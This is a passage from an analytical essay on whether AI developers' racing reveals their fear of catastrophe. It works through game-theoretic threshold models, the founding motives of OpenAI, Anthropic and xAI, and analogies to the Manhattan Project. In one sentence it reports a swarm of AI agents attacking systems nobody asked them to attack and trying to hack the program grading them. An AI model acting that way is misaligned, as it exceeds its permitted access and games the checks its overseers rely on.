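The follower saves the cost of deploying but suffers the same catastrophe, so the term −pL appears in both payoffs. When a player subtracts one payoff from the other to see whether leading is better than following, that term cancels:

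(1 − 2S)(1 − p)V − I

If the follower would get half the value, nobody would pay anything to be first. Tan expects AGI to give its first owner dominance over everyone else, which makes S about zero. Leading is then better than following whenever V is above I/(1 − p). Tan calls I/(1 − p) the preemption threshold, and it does not depend on L.

Suppose deploying costs 10, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the prize is worth 50. The payoffs then depend on L as follows.

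| Size of the catastrophe (L) | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Advantage of deploying first | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | −10 | 35 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −65 | −100 | 35 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −965 | −1,000 | 35 | 0 |

Making the catastrophe a hundred times worse doesn't change the advantage of deploying first. In the lower two rows, both players would much prefer that nobody deployed, but a player who is sure that the other will deploy can't bring that about.

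Tan compares the preemption threshold with a survival threshold, the value of V above which deploying is better than a payoff of zero. If the follower gets nothing, the survival threshold is (I + pL)/(1 − p). With I at 10 and p at 0.1, the preemption threshold is 11.1 whatever the size of the catastrophe, L, while the survival threshold rises from 22.2 to 122.2 as L goes from 100 to 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A prize of 50 is in that range when L is 1,000.

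The width of the range is pL/(1 − p), so it grows in proportion to L, from 11.1 to 111.1 in this example. Tan's paper has two slips here. Its condition for the range to exist includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. The thresholds instead imply that, for any S below one half, L must be greater than SI/[p(1 − 2S)]. If the follower gets nothing, any L above zero meets this condition. Tan also states that the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold increases with the size of the catastrophe, but that difference is negative and decreases. Neither slip affects Tan's main conclusion, that a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

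The cancellation removes L, but critics of the AI companies mostly argue about p. That stays in the preemption threshold because the leader would also lose its prize in a catastrophe, but its effect is small. The unworried developer (p = 0.1%) would deploy for any prize above 10.0, and the worried one (p = 10%) for any prize above 11.1. An observer could tell them apart only if the prize fell between those two numbers, which would be unlikely for a technology that might be worth trillions.

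### How sure of the rival a developer has to be

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its enemy is deterred too, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −pL. The threshold for attacking is then (I + pL)/(1 − p), the same formula as the survival threshold for AGI, and it rises as war becomes more destructive. The prospect of catastrophe deters countries from attacking because they can avoid catastrophe by holding back.

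So the cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan makes this assumption openly, taking the opponent's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way. In terms of the racing condition, that is the case in which q is 1. If the rival will deploy only with probability q, then abstaining costs qpL instead of pL, and the threshold becomes:

[I + (1 − q)pL] / (1 − p)

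Setting q to 1 gives Tan's preemption threshold, and setting it to 0 gives the survival threshold. For any value in between, the threshold includes part of the catastrophe term. The table shows the smallest prize for which each type of developer would deploy when I is 10 and L is 1,000.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (q) | Worried developer (p = 10%) | Unworried developer (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
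| 1 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 12.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 122.2 | 11.0 |

With a prize of 50, both the worried and the unworried developer would deploy if they were 90% sure that the rival would deploy anyway. If they thought the odds of that were even, only the unworried one would deploy, and an observer could learn a great deal about a developer's fears from whether it raced.

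The worse a developer thinks the catastrophe would be, the surer it has to be that its rival will build AGI anyway before racing makes sense. Tan describes the possible loss from AGI as unbounded. If L is a million and q is 0.99, the developer adds 1,000 to the expected loss, and the worried developer's threshold is over 1,100. A developer with those values would need an enormous prize to justify racing, even if it thought its rival would "almost definitely" build AGI.

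The model also gives the follower the same p as the leader, as though the rival would deploy on the same day. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Tan assumes that p shrinks by a constant proportion with each year of safety research. If ten years of research had brought p down to 10%, an eleventh would bring it down to about 7.9%. With L at 1,000, a developer whose abstention delayed AGI by a year would then face an expected loss of 79 instead of 100, even if the rival was certain to deploy eventually. That would raise the worried developer's threshold from 11.1 to about 34. The lower threshold therefore applies only if the developer believes that AI would arrive about as soon without it.

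Tan accepts that information about rivals could change the result. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years away from AGI, the leader could go back to the survival threshold and take its time. But monitoring might also show a lagging player that it was about to lose, and Tan thinks that player might rush out an unsafe system in self-defense.

### Whether the race is an arms race

The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued for several years that developers are wrong to think they are in an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with the many technologies that people could have pursued for profit or advantage and mostly didn't. Countries with very different cultures have all barely pursued human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, without a treaty to restrain them. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines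 against strep A, a bacterium that kills half a million people a year.

These cases show that a valuable technology can be delayed for decades, so some technologies can be stopped. They are weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because few of Grace's examples had nearly as much money behind them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

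Grace's other argument is about incentives. In a simple arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that if anyone builds, both players lose everything. A player's expected payoffs become:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
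|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

In this game, each player's best move is to do whatever its rival does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to switch, so racing is no longer inevitable even for selfish players. A player who understands the game and still races must think the other is reasonably likely to build.

A developer doesn't have to think it very likely that AI will be built anyway. With these payoffs, building is better once q is above 0.2, because letting the rival win is as bad as extinction. The 50% chance of doom also matters. At 10%, with everything else unchanged, the game becomes an arms race again, in which building is always better. Restraint by both sides becomes stable again at 10% if extinction is ten times as bad as losing to the rival. Grace says the numbers are made up, and the example is most useful for showing which ones matter. A worried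 developer is in an arms race if it sees losing to a rival as nearly as bad as extinction, but probably not if it thinks extinction is far worse.

Besides leading or following, a developer can work on making its rival's AI safer. In another of Grace's models, a player divides its effort between building AI and making it safe, and half the value of its safety work passes to its opponent, who puts everything into speed. With a 7% chance that AI with the wrong goals causes doom, the player does best to work only on safety and let the opponent win, because that makes the opponent's AI much safer. Grace doesn't claim that the model is very good, and it may be optimistic to expect a reckless opponent to use so much of someone else's safety research. But in this model, a selfish player shouldn't race even though q is 1.

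*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is mainly about governments, though much of its reasoning applies to companies. It starts with the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk of war. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might lose its lead if others steal its models or sabotage its data centers.

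On these revised numbers, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races (1 against 0). A player with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this conclusion by arguing that a player's choice influences its rival's. If racing makes the rival certain to race, holding back is the better choice as long as it brings the chance that the rival races below two thirds. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the calculation shows how much their case depends on influence over rivals.

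They take no stand on what a player should do if its rival will certainly race no matter what, which is the case Tan models. They think that case is unrealistic because no actor is guaranteed to race. In 2025 they argued that countries weren't yet in a race to AGI, pointing to modest government investment and to researchers who still moved freely between labs and countries. That evidence is less useful to a company whose competitors release stronger models every few months.

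### Racing raises everyone else's q

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race to AGI could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". When a developer speeds up because it expects others to build AI, it gives them a reason to expect that it will build AI too.

Suppose two worried developers, like the one with an equally risky rival in the earlier example, each race if they think the other is more than 91% likely to build. If both start at 95%, both race, and each soon sees that it was right about the other. If both start at 50%, both abstain, which also turns out to be justified. The two pairs have the same values and fear of catastrophe, and differ only in what they expected of each other at the start.

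OpenAI's history may be an example. Altman's case for starting a new project was that someone would build AI anyway and it shouldn't be Google. One commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* argues that founding OpenAI heated up a race in which Google's DeepMind had previously had no real competition. This is hard to test, since somebody else might have started a similar company a year or two later. But Google certainly has a stronger reason to hurry now than it did in 2015, and OpenAI is one of the competitors it has to worry about.

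The rule that Anthropic announced in February 2026 could work the same way. If every frontier developer reserved the right to go ahead with a dangerous system whenever its rivals were close behind, each could end up going ahead because of the others, and would be truthful in giving that as its reason.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, suggests that people confuse developers racing with racing being in their interest. Grace imagines several cities, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste doesn't show that the horses are worth having. But once people assume that their rivals can't be dissuaded, they stop trying to dissuade them, which keeps q high.

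### A convenient belief

A developer that wants to build advanced AI has a motive to believe that someone else will build it anyway. The belief lets the developer stay in business with a clear conscience, even if it fears what AI will do. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but that it matters a lot to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. Grace added that talk of an arms race helps them feel that they need to pursue their own interests.

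The timing of Anthropic's essay has added to the same suspicion. Quartz noted that the company argued against pausing alone in the same week that it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and shortly after it had raised $65 billion. A pause would have been extremely expensive then. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic would have had the same reasons to doubt the value of pausing alone even with little money.

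People can also sincerely hold convenient beliefs. Someone in the discussion of the OpenAI emails also remarked that people like Musk and Altman tend to want to do the most important thing, and to believe they would do it better than anyone else. If so, they would have found some reason to build AI themselves even if Google had behaved impeccably. The belief that AI will be built anyway would then come partly from wanting to race, and a developer that gave it as its reason for racing would be honest but mistaken about its own motives.

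An observer can still learn something from racing, but what it shows about fear depends on what else the observer knows. Suppose that half of 100 developers are worried, and that half of the worried and half of the unworried believe AI is coming anyway. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every unworried developer races, and that worried ones race only if they hold that belief. Then 75 developers race, and 50 of them believe AI is coming anyway, including all 25 who are worried. An observer who learns only that a developer races should raise the chance that it believes AI is coming anyway from 50% to 67%, and lower the chance that it is worried from 50% to 33%.

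Suppose the observer also learns that the developer believes AI is coming anyway. Fifty of the racing developers hold that belief, and 25 of those 50 are worried, so the chance that this one is worried goes back up to 50%. Its racing is then no evidence about its fear, because every developer with that belief would have raced. Real developers don't divide this neatly, and some worried ones would race without the belief because they want what success would bring. But critics often infer a lack of fear from racing at companies whose leaders have said for years that someone will build the technology regardless.

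How much those statements should count depends on whom the leaders were talking to. An unworried developer would race anyway, so it has little need in private for the idea that AI is inevitable, but the idea is very useful for answering people who publicly ask why it doesn't stop. Altman's private remark from 2015 is therefore more informative than an essay published in the week of a stock market filing, though it would be more informative still if he had written it to someone whose support he didn't need.

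## Why might a developer that fears AI more race harder?

In 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. The second idea can give a developer who fears AI a reason to hurry. Suppose a nervous passenger takes the wheel from a drunk friend who is determined to drive home. The trip is less dangerous with her driving, and she has more reason to take over if the road is icier, so her decision to drive doesn't suggest that she thinks the road is safe.

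The comparative-safety rationale applies this reasoning to AI. A developer that accepts it tries to build advanced AI first because it thinks a rival would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. By itself, the belief that AI is coming anyway only weakens the case for stopping. If the developer also believes its rival is more dangerous (p_rival is higher than p_self), fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to go faster.

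### Companies founded against a rival

Musk's private emails about Google's DeepMind, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show this reasoning. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". His answer was to hire the best people at almost any price. In January 2018 he called for "immediate and dramatic action" to keep up with Google, and that December, after leaving OpenAI's board, he told its leaders that without billions of dollars a year they should forget it.

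Musk might have written much the same emails if he had simply hated losing. He also advised his colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sensible in business, but a developer that overestimates its rivals will also overestimate the good it does by racing them.

OpenAI's founders feared that someone would use AI to become a dictator, as well as that AI would escape human control. In September 2017, two of Musk's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, but said the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk himself become a dictator. Someone can have this fear while thinking that AI is easy to control, since a controllable AI would be more useful to a dictator than an uncontrollable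 one. So a developer can race because it fears a rival and still think its own AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei explained that his group had become convinced that AI systems would keep improving as developers gave them more data and computing power. He said OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed, but the group didn't feel that they were serious enough about building such a powerful technology safely. Amodei had given Fortune (2023) a less personal reason for leaving, which was that his group was unusually convinced both that bigger models would be better and that size alone wouldn't give them the right values.

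He has been blunter elsewhere, telling one interviewer that it doesn't work to have a boss "whose motivations are not sincere" (quoted in The Decoder) and asking in another interview why anyone would argue with people they don't trust (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI is now one of Anthropic's main competitors, so these remarks also benefit Anthropic commercially, but his basic complaint about safety has stayed fairly consistent.

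Distrust of OpenAI explains why Amodei left, but not why he started a company that builds the same technology when he could have gone to a university. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". The founders' letter to investors, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), likewise describes a company meant to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Neither passage compares Anthropic with its rivals, but the company does when it argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would take the lead. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy makes the same point, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

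Musk helped start OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google. In 2023, the year he joined the call for a moratorium, he started xAI as a safer alternative to both. Tan describes xAI as Musk's response to what he saw as flaws in OpenAI's and Google's systems, with the stated goal of building a "maximum truth-seeking AI". In April 2023, Musk said on Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

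### How fear lowers the bar for going first

In Tan's basic model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out because both players face the same risk whoever goes first. He then drops that assumption and lets a developer believe that it is safer than its rival. If the follower gets none of the prize, the advantage of deploying first becomes:

(1 − p_self)V − I + L(p_rival − p_self)

As before, V is the value of success, I is the cost of deploying and L is the loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the expected loss that the developer thinks it prevents by getting there before its rival, and it grows in proportion to L. The smallest prize for which going first is worthwhile is then:

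[I − L(p_rival − p_self)] / (1 − p_self)

Suppose deploying costs 10, and a worried developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% from its own AI and 15% from its rival's. An unworried developer puts these risks at 0.1% and 0.15%, so it also thinks its rival's AI is 1.5 times as risky as its own. The table shows the smallest prize for which each developer would deploy.

| Size of the catastrophe (L) | Worried developer | Unworried developer |
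|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | Below 0 | 9.5 |

Without the premium, the worried developer's threshold would be 11.1 in every row. With it, the threshold falls to 5.6 when L is 100. When L is 200, the developer would deploy even for no prize, because going first reduces its expected loss by 10, which equals the cost of deploying. When L is 1,000, it would go first even if success had a somewhat negative value.

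Once L is above 20, the worried developer will deploy for a smaller prize than the unworried one. If L were 100 and the prize 7, only the worried developer would deploy, so deploying would be evidence of fear. Dean Baker and other critics infer the opposite from racing. Tan concludes that the people most concerned about catastrophe, and about their rivals' weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race.

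The premium depends on the gap between the two risks. A developer that put the risk of catastrophe at 25% both for itself and for its rival would be more frightened than the one in the table, but it would have no premium. The premium also depends on how likely the rival is to deploy, so the same fear can make a developer hurry when it is sure the rival will deploy and hold back when it isn't. If the rival will deploy only with probability q, the premium becomes L(q·p_rival − p_self), which is positive in this example only if q is above two thirds. If q were one half and L were 200, the worried developer's threshold would rise to 16.7 instead of falling to 0.

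The premium also matters less if the prize is enormous, because a developer that expects to earn trillions would meet every threshold in the table, whatever it thought of its rival. The premium makes the most difference to a developer that cares little about money or fame and would have stayed out if a more careful company had been leading.

### Not everyone can be the safest

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each thought they would be more careful than the companies already in the field. They could all have been right at the time, if each new company was safer than the ones before it. But Tan notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all continued to justify their companies' speed by claiming to be safer than their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic can't each be safer than the other. When both believe they are, both have an extra reason to win and race harder, even if they are equally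 safe.

A developer that races because it fears AI can be honestly mistaken about whether racing helps. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one person who badly overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century. Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two in 1859.

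The curse gets worse as the group grows. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With five people, at least one would do so about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds a cutoff above zero. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, the best cutoff in one version of their model is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

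Bostrom and colleagues' proposal has critics. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is a flaw in how people reason and doesn't affect everyone who can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people would correct for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the group also concedes that history doesn't clearly support its advice.

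The model fits the question of whether anyone should build advanced AI better than the question of who should, because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. The comparative-safety rationale depends on who takes it, but a similar selection effect applies. Suppose five equally careful people each consider starting an AI company, and random errors give each an even chance of concluding that they would be safer than the others. There is a 97% chance that at least one reaches that conclusion, and only the people who reach it start companies. People who run AI companies would therefore tend to overrate their own caution even if nobody was biased to begin with, because those who underrated theirs stayed out.

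Real founders are probably biased as well. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over an injured motorcyclist's lawsuit, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same evidence from a real case and guessed what a judge had awarded. When they learned their side before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, although failure cost both sides money. When they learned it afterwards, 6% failed. Plaintiffs expected a larger award than defendants did, and the gap was much wider among pairs who knew their side before reading.

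Something similar may happen when AI leaders compare their companies' safety with that of their rivals. Musk wrote about DeepMind's philosophy after he had co-founded a competitor. Amodei's group judged OpenAI in 2020, while they still worked there, so they knew it well and had no company of their own to defend, though people about to quit aren't neutral either. Their judgment is therefore better evidence than any comparison Anthropic makes now. In both cases the leaders could be sincere but wrong about their rivals, so evidence that a company isn't especially safe doesn't show that its leaders never feared AI.

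### What a new competitor does to the risk

Even a developer that really is safer may increase the danger by joining the race, because its entry may leave everyone less time for safety work. OpenAI competed with Google for staff from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each.

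The emails also contain evidence that OpenAI helped the rival it feared. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to get its results on simulated parkour, and that DeepMind openly acknowledged this in its papers. Six months later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

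The founders had heard a similar warning in January 2016, soon after OpenAI began, when someone wrote to Musk that its plan to share its work might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as AI got closer, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. His reply addressed unscrupulous people copying OpenAI's work, but not how a second well-funded laboratory would affect the pace of AI development.

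Amodei has worried about the pace too. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race".

Tan says that developers who rush in to save the world make the race faster and more dangerous, but he doesn't calculate by how much. We can work out an example using his assumption that each year of safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion. Suppose a rival working alone would deploy after ten years of research, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and a new competitor could get its own risk down to 10% in the same time. The table shows what happens if competition makes AI arrive sooner.

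| AI arrives after | Newcomer builds it | Rival builds it | Even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10.0% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine years | 12.6% | 18.1% | 15.4% |
| Eight years | 15.8% | 21.9% | 18.9% |

If the newcomer had stayed out, the risk would have been 15%. If it has an even chance of winning, losing one year to competition is enough to cancel the benefit of its entry. Losing two years raises the risk above 15% even if the newcomer is certain to win.

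A newcomer with little chance of winning has even less room for error. If it had a one-in-ten chance and didn't affect the pace, it would lower the risk only from 15% to 14.5%, and a very slight acceleration would cancel that. In February 2018 Musk thought that even with Tesla's money behind it, OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. Nobody knows how much OpenAI's founding shortened the time available for safety research. But founders who compare their own carefulness with a rival's, without considering how their arrival will affect both, can easily conclude that they are reducing a risk they are raising.

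### When the feared rival drops out

Under the comparative-safety rationale, a developer that races because it fears a particular rival should ease off if that rival gives up, and should race at least somewhat less urgently if the rival proves equally careful.

Suppose the prize is worth 50 to the worried developer, whose L is 1,000. While a more dangerous rival is certain to deploy, the developer would go first even for no prize. If the rival turns out to be just as safe, the prize must exceed a threshold of 11.1, so the developer still deploys, but only because it wants the prize and thinks AI is coming anyway. If the rival drops out, the threshold rises to 122.2 and the developer should stop. With a prize of 500, it would deploy in all three cases. A developer that never slows down may therefore have sincerely feared its rival while also wanting the prize very much.

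The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A few months earlier, Brockman had written, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." A developer that cared more about safety than about winning would make this promise, but the draft leaves OpenAI to decide which rivals count as safety-conscious, and a company in a race is badly placed to judge that fairly.

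A developer already ahead of its more dangerous rivals could also give up some of its lead to work on safety. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI, largely because it had concentrated early on business customers. But Axios added that the lead might not last, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. A company in that position can nearly always find a reason to think it can't slow down yet.

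The race to build the atomic bomb is a cleaner case, in which a feared rival really did drop out. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he started Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. Early in 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to join the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. He wanted the Allies to have one so that Hitler wouldn't dare to use his.

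That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled, but The New York Review of Books reports that this wasn't what made him leave. By his own account in *Joseph Rotblat*, he was by then very unhappy about the work, but stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

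Nearly everyone else stayed, including many who had joined mainly because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, lists the reasons his colleagues gave him. The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared speaking up would damage their careers. Rotblat thought the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

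Rotblat is only one witness, and because he left, he may have been harsh in judging those who stayed. The authorities also forbade him to discuss his decision once he had announced it, so he was relying on earlier conversations and on what people told him long afterwards. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to finish the bomb, so the fact that other scientists stayed doesn't show that they had never been afraid of Hitler.

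The fear of a German bomb that brought scientists to Los Alamos was probably real, but it stopped being their reason to continue. By the time it was out of date, they had an unfinished experiment, a career and another enemy. Something similar could happen in an AI company. Its founders may be telling the truth when they say they started it because they feared a more reckless rival, but that may explain very little about why thousands of employees are still racing ten years later.

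Stated reasons can mislead even when they fit a person's conduct. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, left behind in Poland. A colleague who believed it would not have known that he was leaving because of the German bomb.

AI developers are unlikely to face as clear a test as the scientists at Los Alamos. Germany was a single rival, and its bomb project could end. Musk feared DeepMind in 2016 and OpenAI as well by 2023, and if both closed tomorrow, xAI could still cite Anthropic or a Chinese company as a rival.

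## Can staying at the frontier be a safety strategy?

A developer that races to beat a reckless rival reduces the danger only if it wins. Anthropic's leaders say they can also make AI safer just by being among the leading companies, even if another company builds the most powerful system first. Supporters of this frontier-presence strategy think a company has to be at or near the frontier to do useful safety research, set industry norms and influence policy.

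Dario Amodei calls his version of this strategy the "Race to the Top". His fullest account of it is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the end of November. The strategy is to prove that careful practices are possible and use market pressure to get other companies to adopt them. Amodei denies that it is a plan to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) praises the strategy but blurs this distinction, describing it as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms.

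Suppose the chance that somebody's AI causes a catastrophe is 15% if a developer stays out and 12% if it takes part. Taking part then makes everyone safer, even if a rival always has the strongest system. Amodei thinks companies can change these odds a great deal, rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed, and says the right choices could make the risks "very small". Someone who thinks this way can put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, as Amodei did in 2025, and keep building because they expect to lower it.

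### Safety research on the newest models

Safety research is a reason to build frontier models only if researchers can learn things from the newest models that they can't learn from older ones, and if they can't get access to the newest models without working for a company that builds them.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a good case that newer models are more useful to study. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He contrasts them with a swarm of OpenAI's agents that recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them, which nobody could have observed in a 2023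 chatbot.

But safety research is a stronger reason to have current models than to build more advanced ones. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and if he is right, researchers don't urgently need newer ones. He more or less accepts this, since he now wants to slow down and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His change of mind is consistent with the strategy, because a developer that raced mainly to do research should become less eager to race once its models are worth studying.

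Outsiders may be able to study a frontier company's models without owning the company. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who get roughly the same access as employees. If every developer did this, safety researchers could examine the newest systems without helping to build them. So far, these evaluators depend on companies that are willing to let them in, and Amodei can fairly say that Anthropic volunteered.

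### Practices that rivals copy

For a company's good example to spread, rivals have to notice it and gain something by following it. Amodei thinks competition for staff gives them a reason to follow. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few people. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have the same effect.

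This is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But it is one executive's recollection, and he doesn't say what X was or which company adopted it. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, and may cite X for that reason. Rivals would then get a false impression of how much X matters to recruits.

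There is some evidence that companies do improve. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with more outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, though xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused OpenAI's or Meta's improvement. More tellingly, CA23 (2026), who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still believes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

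A company that is good at setting norms can also lower them, since other companies can copy it when it drops restrictions. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped their bans on military uses and sought defense partnerships. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, remarked in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), "Boy oh boy has that changed." People disagree about whether military work is dangerous, and each company may have been responding to government demand rather than copying the others.

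### Whether safety-minded people should work there

A frontier company can also use its reputation to attract people who care about safety to work on the strongest systems. This helps if they can influence what the company does and wouldn't have done more good elsewhere.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, doubts both. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he admits that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he thinks their work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He would like some of those who leave to join groups like LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to design AI that won't scheme against people.

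Amodei's recruiting story implies the reply that if everyone who cared about safety refused to work at frontier companies, no company could attract better staff by being careful, and rivals would have less reason to copy careful practices. This holds only if at least one company deserves such people, and Bengio says no frontier company is prepared to build AI safely.

Bengio also infers from the chief executives' conduct that they think the race is unstoppable. Sam Altman had told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio replies that what the companies have done is "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". Believing the race is unstoppable is compatible with a great deal of fear, though Dean Baker and others infer from racing that the leaders aren't frightened. Bengio knows from experience that a scientist can also avoid the question.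 He writes that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

### A voice in policy, and the money to pay for research

Staying at the frontier to influence policy works as a safety strategy only if politicians listen to a leading company more than they would to outside experts, and the company asks for rules that make AI safer even when they are bad for its business.

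Politicians do listen to frontier developers. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that it shared a draft with a few congressional offices. Altman and Amodei both addressed the Security Council, but so did Bengio, who doesn't run a frontier company, though few other outsiders are as famous as he is.

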